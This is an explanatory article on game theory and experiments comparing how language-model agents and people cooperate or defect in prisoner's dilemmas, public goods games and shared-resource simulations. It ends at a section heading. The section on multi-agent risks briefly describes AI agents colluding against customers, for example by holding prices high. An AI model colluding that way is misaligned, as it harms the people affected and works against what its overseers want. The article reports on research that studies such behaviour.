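# Will AI Agents Defect Where People Would Cooperate? Cooperative AI, Game Theory and Bargaining

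## Social dilemmas: what game theory predicts and what people do

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result also depends on what the others choose. Economists, biologists and political scientists use it to analyse markets, evolution and arms races. Since 1950, researchers have also had people play its simplest games, usually for money, to see what they do. Many of these games are social dilemmas, in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if nobody cooperates. Robyn Dawes, in *Social Dilemmas* (1980), gave the example of soldiers in a large battle. Each soldier is safer taking no chances, whatever the others do, but if none of them takes chances they are routed, which is worse for them all.

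Game theory predicts that self-interested players will fail to cooperate in social dilemmas, but people often do cooperate. AI agents, which are programs that choose actions and carry them out, now buy, negotiate and schedule for people and deal with other agents doing the same, so it matters whether they behave as the theory predicts or as people do. The comparison needs some care because the theory's prediction depends on an assumption about what players want, and people's behaviour varies a good deal from one experiment to the next.

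### The prisoner's dilemma and its solution

The best-known social dilemma has two players, who choose at the same time and without talking. Each can cooperate, which means giving up some personal gain to benefit the group, or defect, which means benefiting personally while leaving the group worse off. The table shows each player's payoff, the points or money they receive for each outcome, with the row player's payoff first.

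| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The same payoffs arise if each player starts with one point and can either keep it, which is defecting, or give it away, in which case the other player receives two.

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is one point better in both cases, so a player who wants points does not need to guess what the other will do. Game theorists call an action dominant if it is best for a player whatever the others do. Defection is dominant for both players, so both defect and each gets 1 point, although each could have had 2 if both had cooperated.

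Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. An equilibrium doesn't have to be good for any player. A player who switches alone from mutual defection drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can go from 2 to 3 by switching alone.

That game is one-shot, meaning it is played once. In a repeated game, the same players meet several times and know the earlier moves, so they can punish defection or reward cooperation later. If they know how many rounds there will be, the theory still predicts that they will defect in every round. With ten rounds, there is no later round in which to punish anyone for defecting in the tenth, so both players defect. Both can foresee this in round nine, so nothing they do then affects round ten, and they defect in round nine too. The same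 reasoning, called backward induction, continues back to the first round. Each player ends up with 10 points, when steady cooperation would have brought 20. The argument assumes that both players care only about points and that each is sure the other does too.

The argument depends on a known last round, so it doesn't apply when there isn't one. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Cooperating throughout is worth 2/(1 − δ) points on average. Defecting now earns 3 points immediately and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting when δ is one half or more, so cooperation can then be an equilibrium between purely self-interested players. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and the theory alone does not determine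 which will occur.

### Related games

Small changes to the payoff table create games with different problems. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) distinguishes these games by the motive for defecting, which can be greed (the wish to get more than mutual cooperation would give) or fear (of being the only one to cooperate). The prisoner's dilemma involves both motives.

| Game | Both cooperate | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Both defect | Motive to defect |
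|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | greed and fear |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | fear |
| Chicken | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | greed |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can settle for a hare alone. Cooperating brings the best payoff if the other player cooperates and the worst if the other does not. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so the players need to trust each other to hunt the stag. With these payoffs, a player should cooperate if the chance that the other will do so is above one half. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Swerving is cooperation, and if both defect, they crash. Each player does best to do the opposite of what the other does, so in the equilibria where each picks one action for certain, one swerves and the other drives on.

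The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. For example, four players each receive 10 points and choose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. Each point contributed gives every player half a point, so the group gains one point overall but the contributor loses half a point. Giving nothing is therefore the dominant action, even though all four players would double their points if they all gave everything.

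In the trust game, a sender passes any part of a sum of money to a receiver. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the receiver then returns as much or as little as they like. A receiver who cares only about money returns nothing, and a sender who foresees this sends nothing.

### Payoff and utility

All these predictions hold for players who care only about their own points. Game theory itself does not require that. It uses utility, a number that represents everything a player cares about in an outcome, which may include fairness or the other player's payoff. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) call the numbers in their games material payoffs, make no claim about how these relate to utility, and describe defection as dominant for participants who maximise money.

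The difference can reverse the prediction. In the game above, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point so that the other player gains 2. A player who values the other's points more than half as much as their own will cooperate whatever the other does, which makes cooperation the dominant action. If the player values both players' points equally, for example, the outcomes are worth 4 (both cooperate), 3 (only one cooperates) and 2 (both defect). A dislike of unequal outcomes can turn the same game into something closer to a stag hunt. So a person who cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has not refuted game theory, because they may have made a mistake or wanted something other than points.

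The drawback of this flexibility is that the theory predicts nothing if any choice can be put down to a taste for making it. Experiments can more easily test the version in which players care only about their points, but that version describes people badly. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed 35 years of published prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that pure self-interest usually did not fit the results. The size of the monetary stakes even had the opposite effect to the one self-interest predicted.

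### How often people cooperate

The usual estimate is that people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) takes this figure from meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier experiments) and uses it as a human baseline for language models. It also reports that people in public goods games of the kind described above contribute an average of 37.7% of what they receive. This second figure is a share of the money rather than a rate of cooperation, so it could come from a few people giving everything or from everybody giving a little. In trust games, senders pass on about half of what they have, and receivers return about 37% of the tripled amount. A sender who passes on 5 points therefore gets back roughly 5.5, a small gain.

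On average, only 37% of people cooperate in the one-shot game, so an AI agent that defects may not be departing from human behaviour. But cooperation rates vary widely. Gächter and colleagues ran eight versions of the game with different payoffs. Students at the University of Nottingham cooperated in 28% to 49% of cases, depending on the version, again averaging 37%. When 1,609 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each played one of the same eight games once, between 47% and 64% cooperated, and cooperators were the majority in most versions. The mix of players can also matter. Capraro (2018) pooled data on 7,322 people in the United States from the same marketplace and found that women cooperated more than men.

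Other experiments found much less cooperation. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compares the results of one by Pedro Dal Bó with those of language models. In Dal Bó's experiment, cooperation was only about 10% in one-shot games, 21% in games of four rounds, and 38% when each round had a 75% chance of leading to another. The last two kinds of game have the same expected length, four rounds, but players know when the game will end only in the first. So people do respond to the logic of backward induction, but far less completely than the theory requires.

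Some of the cooperation may come from players misunderstanding the game. *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (2016) reports average cooperation of 29% in prisoner's dilemmas, 40% in chicken and 46% in stag hunts. Cooperation reached only 80% in another game, where cooperating is the dominant action. The remaining one in five choices lowered the player's own payoff without benefiting the other player, so either error or a wish to come out ahead of the other player must explain some of the play. Confusion cannot explain all of the cooperation, however. The Nottingham students had to answer eight questions about each game correctly before they could choose, and they still cooperated more than a third of the time.

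The pattern of the choices is also evidence against it. Gächter and colleagues found that cooperation rose with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection in every experiment they ran, and that people were more likely to cooperate if they thought their partner probably would. Neither the size of the payoffs nor a guess about the partner would affect a player who wants only points, as long as the payoffs stay in the same order.

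The evidence on which other payoffs matter is less settled. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, analysed 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and concluded that the risk of cooperating while the other player defects best explained differences in cooperation between one-shot games. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed those data using only the games that meet the standard definition of a prisoner's dilemma, including the condition that mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. The effect of risk was then much smaller and no longer statistically significant. Their own experiments, which varied one incentive at a time, also found no effect of risk. The restricted sample had only 36 games, so it could have missed a modest effect, but the controlled experiments are better evidence. In any case, a cooperation rate from one set of payoffs is a poor benchmark for a game with different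 payoffs.

In repeated games of known length, cooperation also depends on experience. Affonso gives 10 to 20% as the usual human cooperation rate in the last round, where defection can no longer be punished. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-analysed five earlier experiments in which people played a whole repeated game, then another with a new partner, and so on. In their first game, between 10% and 37% of players cooperated in the final round, depending on the treatment. In their last game, between 0% and 27% did, and the rate was below 10% in most treatments. Affonso's figure therefore describes people somewhere between beginners and practised players.

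With experience, people cooperated more in the opening round of the ten-round games, with the rate rising from 61% to 93% in one experiment. They learned to cooperate conditionally up to some round and then defect. Once they had settled into this habit, they gradually began defecting earlier, moving in the direction backward induction predicts. Embrey and colleagues' simulations suggest that where the payoffs favour cooperation, some of it may survive even long experience.

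Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied the process for longer than a laboratory session allows. They had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 1, which are the payoffs in the first table doubled, plus 1. For about a week, the first defection in a game came earlier and earlier, as expected, and then the trend stopped. About 40% of the players never made a habit of defecting first. They kept cooperating as long as their partner did, and earned clearly less than the others as a result.

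If a self-interested player in a repeated game thinks the partner is likely enough to be a conditional cooperator, the best plan is to cooperate for most of the game and defect near the end. Much of the cooperation people show in repeated games may therefore come from self-interest and the expectation that others will reciprocate. This motive is absent in one-shot games and final rounds, so they are a cleaner test of whether someone will cooperate when defecting would earn them more.

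A claim that AI agents defect "where people would cooperate" needs to specify which people, which game, what payoffs and how much practice. An agent that cooperates 30% of the time does so about as often as Nottingham students in a one-shot dilemma, much less often than online workers, and much more often than practised players in a final round.

### Cooperative AI

Research on how machines should handle such situations has been known as cooperative AI since 2020. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI research should work directly on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Much earlier work had trained single agents, or teams whose members all wanted the same thing. Dafoe and colleagues wanted more attention to mixed motives, where trust, deception and commitment become problems.

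They grouped the necessary capabilities under four headings. Agents need to understand others' beliefs and incentives, communicate with them, and make commitments that others can rely on. They also need institutions, from informal norms to legal systems, that make cooperation easier. One of their examples of commitment is a driver who is waiting for a parking space and blocking the cars behind. The driver would gladly let those cars pass if the people in them could credibly promise not to take the space.

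The proposal also warned that a group that cooperates well can use this to shut others out, and that some cooperative capabilities are close to coercive ones, since an agent that can make a credible promise can usually make a credible threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025), covers the dangers in more detail. It distinguishes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to act together; conflict, in which agents with different goals harm one another; and collusion, in which agents cooperate when people would rather they did not. Collusion shows that cooperation can harm others. For example, two sellers who both keep their prices high have solved their own prisoner's dilemma, but their customers pay more.

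### Three readings of the question

Whether AI agents will defect where people would cooperate depends on what the agents are trying to do. Experiments differ in the goals they give agents, often with little comment, and there are three main cases.

**Agents trained on their own payoff.** Reinforcement learning makes an agent's actions more likely when they bring more reward. If two such learners play the one-shot game, one cooperating with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, the first can expect 1 − *p* + 2*q* points. Raising *p* lowers this number whatever *q* is, so training pushes *p* towards zero, and the same happens to *q*. If both begin at 0.25, as the learners in Baumann's experiments did, each can expect 1.25 points at the start and 1 point after both have learned to defect. Without intervention, Baumann's learners came to defect in several such games, but they came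 to cooperate when an additional agent handed out rewards and penalties designed to raise the total payoff. Because these agents are trained to pursue their own payoff, as the theory assumes, we should expect them to defect in a one-shot dilemma. This prediction is less certain for learners that can remember earlier rounds, because they are in a repeated game, and it fails if the designer rewards them for the group's total.

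In some experiments, researchers instruct an agent to maximise its own payoff. The agent is usually a language model that has already learned from a great deal of human writing. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the correct way to follow that instruction. A model that cooperated would have reasoned badly or let some other consideration override the instruction. The results are therefore evidence about the model's competence and obedience, but only weak evidence about how it would act for someone who had just asked it to get a job done.

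**Agents not told to seek points.** Affonso's sample prompt describes a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, lists the points for each combination of choices and the moves so far, and asks for the next choice. It does not tell the model to want points. Game theory makes no prediction for a player until its utility is specified, and here the utility has to be inferred from the model's choices. This setup is the closest in form to the human experiments, in which researchers typically explain the payoffs and leave the decision to the participant. But the Nottingham students took home £4.79 on average, and more if they defected at the right moment, whereas a language model has nothing to spend its points on and gives up nothing it could use by cooperating. This makes 70% cooperation less impressive from a model than from people, and it makes temptation a weaker explanation for a model that defects nearly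 every time.

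## Reasoning models in public goods games

Some of the best-known evidence that AI agents defect comes from experiments that gave the models no goal. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The tested models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

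The main game is again a four-player public goods game in which the pot doubles, but here each player starts with 100 points and must give all of them or none. If all four give, each ends with 200 points, but a player who keeps the points while the other three give ends with 250.

Li and Shirado ran each condition 100 times. GPT-4o (released in May 2024) contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. Making it write out five or six reasoning steps first cut that rate by about 60%, and with fifteen steps the rate was 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had almost the same effect. People contribute about 38% of their money in such games, so reasoning brought GPT-4o from far more generous than people to roughly as generous.

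Keeping the points was not obviously the right answer. Li and Shirado told the models that everything beyond the rules, including future interaction, was uncertain, so that the models would not play as if in a known last round. A player who expects to meet the same group again may have a selfish reason to give.

### Five pairs of models

Li and Shirado also compared five ordinary models with reasoning versions from the same developers. They added a prisoner's dilemma, also played by giving or keeping 100 points, and a dictator game, in which the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has none. The table shows how often each model gave in the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma, and the average share it gave away in the dictator game. The first figure in each cell is for the model without reasoning.

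| Models | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96% / 20% | 95% / 16% | 50% / 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100% / 2% | 96% / 3% | 47% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 49% / 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without / with extended thinking | 99% / 93% | 100% / 96% | 41% / 32% |
| Qwen3-30B, without / with extended thinking | 64% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 50% / 10% |

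The reasoning version gave less in every comparison, but the size of the difference varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning, so R1 could not cooperate much less. Claude barely changed. The Claude and Qwen rows are the cleanest tests, because each compares a single model with its reasoning switched off and on, whereas GPT-4o and o1 may differ in other ways. In the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning cut Qwen's cooperation from 100% to 0%, but Claude's only from 100% to 96%.

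Giving was always Option A, a design flaw that could exaggerate the effect if models favour the first option more when they answer without reasoning. But option order can't explain the whole pattern, because DeepSeek-V3 picked Option B in 97% of prisoner's dilemmas without any reasoning, and gifts also fell with reasoning in the dictator game, which has no lettered options.

### Mixed groups over ten rounds

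Keeping the points might still be the better policy if it earns more over time. To test this, Li and Shirado ran groups of four GPT-4o and o1 agents, in every possible mix, for ten rounds. They gave the agents 100 new points each round and told them what the others had done, but not how many rounds there would be.

Groups of only GPT-4o agents kept giving and earned 3,932 points on average. Groups of four o1 agents gave about 20% of the time and earned 740. These figures seem to measure how much more a group earned than if it had kept all its points, a gain of at most 4,000. Total earnings fell with each additional o1 agent in the group.

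Within a mixed group, o1 did better than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds, because a player who keeps its points always finishes the round 100 points ahead of one who gives them. The advantage shrank as GPT-4o gave less in response. o1 gave a little more when grouped with GPT-4o, but not enough to offset the drop in GPT-4o's giving. In groups with two of each model, 57.5% of players gave at first and fewer than half did by the end.

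GPT-4o's steadily high contributions in groups of GPT-4o agents are not typical of language models. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports on ten-round public goods games with three models. Cooperation began at around 40 to 60% and then declined, and it declined faster when the instructions were in Vietnamese than when they were in English.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

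People also tend to contribute less as the rounds go on, unless they can punish those who do not contribute. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models that option, adapting an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) ran with people.

Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group with sanctions or a group without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among its members. With all seven in one group, a contributor got back 0.23 tokens for each token given. Members of the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on each other. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took away three. Before any sanctions, an agent in that group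 earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed. The agents could not talk, and the instructions set no goal.

The first four models in the table are ordinary, and the other five are reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini has three settings for how long it reasons.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 5 or less | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
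| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

People in the 2006 experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and only Llama matched them. Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model. But within o3-mini, contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, the opposite of what Li and Shirado found when they gave GPT-4o more reasoning steps. The evidence from o3-mini is weak because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each of o3-mini at its high setting and o1-preview, compared with five for the others. In the high-setting o3-mini run, the agents swung between cooperating and defecting.

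To enforce cooperation, the people punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while every model rewarded more than it punished.

Each agent had to justify its decisions, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the reasons. Arguments for cooperating were 63 percentage points more common among agents in groups that became more cooperative than among agents in groups where cooperation collapsed. Agents in the collapsing groups appealed more often to the Nash equilibrium (by 32 points) and to the benefits of free-riding (by 28 points). In the group without sanctions, one o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

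A justification written on request may not describe how the model reached its choice, but it can still contain errors. In one, a Llama agent recommended contributing all 20 tokens to raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, the giver loses about three quarters of each token contributed, unless other members respond with rewards or larger contributions, a possibility the agent did mention. Even so, some of ordinary models' cooperation may come from misunderstanding the incentives, as some of people's does.

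### Shared fisheries and pastures

More capable models did better when the task was to keep a shared resource from running out. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it never recovers. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for shepherds on a common pasture and factory owners on a river.

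The agents can take 10 tons each every month without shrinking the stock, or 120 tons each over the twelve months of the simulation. If they empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each and nothing after that. Even an agent that cares only about its own catch has a strong reason to hold back as long as the others do.

GPT-4o kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Smaller models such as Llama-3-8B never kept it going past the first month. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with a few runs per model and found the same gap between large and small models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did best, although DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas.

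The weaker models seem to have failed mostly because they did not foresee how their catches would affect the shared resource. Piatti and colleagues gave each model separate test problems on how the resource grows and how much the agents can safely take. Scores on these tests explained 69% to 92% of the differences in how long the models' communities survived. Communities lasted four months longer on average when the agents were reminded that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues meant the reminder to prompt the moral question "What if everybody does that?", but it also gave the agents the safe amount, so they no longer had to work it out. When the agents could not talk to each other, the better models overused the resource by 22% more.

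None of the models Piatti and colleagues tested was a reasoning model, so their results reflect general ability rather than long deliberation. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested deliberation directly with eight newer models. In his version of the fishery, five agents could propose laws and vote on them, and the lake shrank until it could no longer feed them all. Switching on extended reasoning raised the number of communities that lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving from one in 40 to eleven in 40, but in all eleven the agents had voted to remove members. When Rehm instead gave the community a stocked treasury, it survived just as often, and all five members remained in ten of the eleven successful runs.

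Thinking ahead leads to different conclusions in the two kinds of game. A player who works out the payoffs in a single round of a public goods game learns that giving lowers their own score, while one who does so in the fishery learns that overfishing soon leaves everyone with nothing.

### Intuition and deliberation

Li and Shirado took their title and their explanation from research on people. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided quickly in a public goods game cooperated more than people who took longer. They concluded that intuition favours giving and deliberation reduces it. On this account, people get into the habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in everyday life, where they meet the same people again, and they follow the habit in one-shot games unless they stop to think.

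Later experiments have given conflicting results, which *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues, 2026) reviews. Some studies, including a 2016 meta-analysis by Rand, supported the original finding. Others found that intuition favours self-interest, and a 2020 experiment by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Michele Garagnani found that time pressure had no average effect on cooperation in public goods games. Decision times are also hard to interpret, because people may answer quickly when they find the choice easy, whether or not they cooperate.

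D'Ecclesiis and colleagues had 652 people choose between three ways of dividing 96 points among four players. The most equal division cost the chooser 6 points, worth €0.18. Slower choices were modestly less generous among people who tend to see things from others' point of view, but there was no clear relationship among people who rarely do so. If deliberation makes people less generous at all, the effect is probably small and limited to some people. The drop of more than 60 percentage points in GPT-4o's cooperation is much larger.

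The comparison with people also assumes that models are generous by default. Li and Shirado suggest that GPT-4o's immediate generosity comes from training on human feedback, which rewards helpful behaviour. They trace the selfishness of reasoning models to techniques first developed for contests such as poker, in which one player's gain is another's loss. This is a guess they did not test, and it fits two of the models badly. DeepSeek-V3's immediate answers were mostly selfish, and Claude stayed generous after thinking. Whether a model's first answer is generous or selfish seems to depend on how its developer trained it.

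### Treating the game as an exercise

Another explanation is that a model with room to reason treats the prompt as an exercise from a game theory course. The usual solution is to assume that the player wants only points and pick the option with the larger payoff. In one five-step trial, GPT-4o compared the outcomes of giving and keeping, and its last step was to allow for uncertainty and maximise self-interest, although Li and Shirado had not given it that aim. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues even told their agents that they were in "a public goods game", a phrase that appears in many papers alongside the prediction that nobody will contribute.

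Li and Shirado's other games test this explanation. In the dictator game, the textbook answer for a self-interested player is to give nothing. o1 did so in only 16% of trials and gave away 42% of its points on average, although it kept everything in 80% of public goods games. In the ultimatum game, a partner offers the model part of 100 points, and both get nothing if the model refuses. A self-interested player should accept almost any offer. DeepSeek-R1 demanded at least 22 points on average, compared with 10 for DeepSeek-V3, so reasoning moved the model further from the textbook answer. Reasoning models evidently do not just recall the selfish solution to every game.

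A less academic prompt also made little difference in the one check that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues made. They rewrote their game as a story for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, and Llama still cooperated while o1-mini still defected. Two models are too few to rule the explanation out, particularly as wording strongly affects models in other experiments.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven openly available models play repeated dilemmas in which each round had a 99% chance of leading to another. They told the agents to aim for long-term rewards, so cooperation could be the right choice even for a selfish player. Step-by-step reasoning still often reduced cooperation. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B, given a record of 80 earlier rounds, cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly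 but 6.9% when it reasoned first. The written reasoning often focused on past defections, which may have made retaliation easier to justify.

Liu and colleagues then trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about future consequences in a public goods game. With the same long record, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to nearly 100%. It also cooperated nearly 100% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, which were not in its training examples. The researchers had chosen the examples for their style of reasoning, not for the final choice, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate as well as to look ahead. Still, it reasoned step by step and cooperated almost every time, so reasoning does not have to lead to defection.

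### Newer reasoning models

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest later comparison. Models played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against fixed programs. Three older models without reasoning, including GPT-4o, cooperated in 43% to 57% of rounds, while three newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated in 52% to 57%. The newer models were no less cooperative overall, but their cooperation depended more on how the other player behaved. They cooperated 91% of the time with a generous program and 18% with one that exploited them.

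De Melo and colleagues also ran a version in which cooperating is the dominant action, so selfish and generous players should both cooperate. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were trying to match the other player, while the newer models always cooperated. Since the older models often missed the better option even in this version, their choices are a poor guide to what they valued.

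These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two generations also differ in size and training. When de Melo and colleagues reduced the newer models' reasoning, those models still did better than the older ones in this second game. In other tests in 2026, newer models defected in one-shot dilemmas with their reasoning switched off, so the contrast between GPT-4o and o1 may be specific to models of that period.

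Differences between developers have lasted longer. In the last round against the generous program, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, although both are reasoning models. Affonso compared models across companies and generations and found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its reasoning ability did.

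## Twenty-five language models compared with people

Affonso drew his conclusion about developers from an experiment in which 25 language models from seven companies played 38 games and made 826,990 choices. Ten of the games tested cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three others, including one in which diners split a restaurant bill equally whatever they order. The other 28 tested coordination, competition, trust, fairness, negotiation, strategic depth and risk.

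The prompts included the number of rounds, usually ten, and labeled the options with neutral letters, such as J and F. Affonso randomized the letters and their order so that any bias a model had toward one letter or the first option would average out. Li and Shirado's experiment lacked this safeguard.

Across the ten cooperation games, the models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The 25 rates averaged 39%, close to the 37% usually given for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but only six models came within five points of the human figure. Extended reasoning made almost no difference in the two models that Affonso tested with and without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% of the time with it and 40% without, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 27% with and 29% without.

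The models differed much less in coordination and strategic depth than in cooperation. The standard deviation of their scores was 6% of the average for coordination and 11% for strategic depth, compared with about 50% for cooperation rates. (Affonso describes the range of cooperation as 48-fold, but without GPT-5 Nano it would be elevenfold.) Competitiveness scores also fell in a narrow band, with no clear differences between developers. So the models that rarely cooperate do not seem to be much better or worse strategists than the others. Models can outdo people in purely competitive games. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* had models and people play rock-paper-scissors against programs with exploitable habits, and found that the best models were capable of deeper strategy than people.

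### The last round

The models knew when each game would end, so the last round shows whether they cooperate when nobody can punish them for defecting. The table gives the results for seven of the models. Its last two columns show how often a model cooperated when its co-player had cooperated or defected in the previous round.

| Model | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After cooperation | After defection |
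|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 100% | 56% | 57% | 93% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 100% | 61% | 32% | 89% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 87% | 54% | 0% | 78% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 90% | 47% | 1.5% | 72% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 63% | 30% | 0% | 63% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 13% | 5.5% | 1.0% | 13% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

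Affonso distinguishes three patterns. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated as often in round ten as in round nine, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 behaved much the same way. Their cooperation fell during the game, mostly right after the first round, when they had found out that some co-players defect.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of games in round nine and in none in round ten. This fits a selfish player who expects the co-player to reciprocate. GPT-4.1 did nearly the same, so the pattern isn't limited to Google's models. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the third pattern and defected almost every time.

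In round ten, the three Claude models' rates are far above the 10 to 20% usual for people, and the Gemini 3 models' rates are below it. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, and notes that it mentions fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasoning even in round ten. He also allows that Claude may simply not apply backward induction to these choices. Both explanations fit the behaviour here, but they could be tested by pointing out to the model that it could now defect at no risk. A model that had overlooked this might then defect, while one that valued cooperation would not. Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 61% to 32%, so even closely related models differ on this point.

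### Reciprocity

Most of the models that cooperated at all did so conditionally. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its co-player cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its co-player defected. This is close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of starting with cooperation and then copying the other player's last move. Affonso calls such models strict reciprocators. He calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders because they cooperated after fewer than 3% of defections, and he compares them to a player who never cooperates again once the other player defects.

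The data do not support a distinction between grudge-holders and strict reciprocators. Tit-for-tat also never cooperates straight after the co-player defects, so a low rate of cooperation at that point is not evidence of a grudge. One would need to know whether the model starts cooperating again once the co-player does. The difference is also tiny. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after about 5 of 181 defections and Claude Opus 4.6 after about 8 of 179. By Affonso's thresholds GPT-4.1 should be a grudge-holder too, but he lists it as a strict reciprocator.

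The two models that defected in almost every round responded little to the co-player's moves. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after the co-player defected (22% of the time) than after the co-player cooperated (14%). A co-player who noticed this would do best to defect every time.

Smaller models may be worse at reciprocity than the large ones in the table. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested openly available models of 7 to 12 billion parameters against fixed strategies from an earlier experiment with people, some generous and some designed to exploit the other player. Ordinary models often kept cooperating with an exploiter, whereas reasoning models tended to take the immediate gain and lose the other player's cooperation. Several of the reasoning models reciprocated more after a short reminder to maximise the total over all rounds, so they were evidently able to reciprocate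 but had been treating each round as if it stood alone.

### Changes between generations

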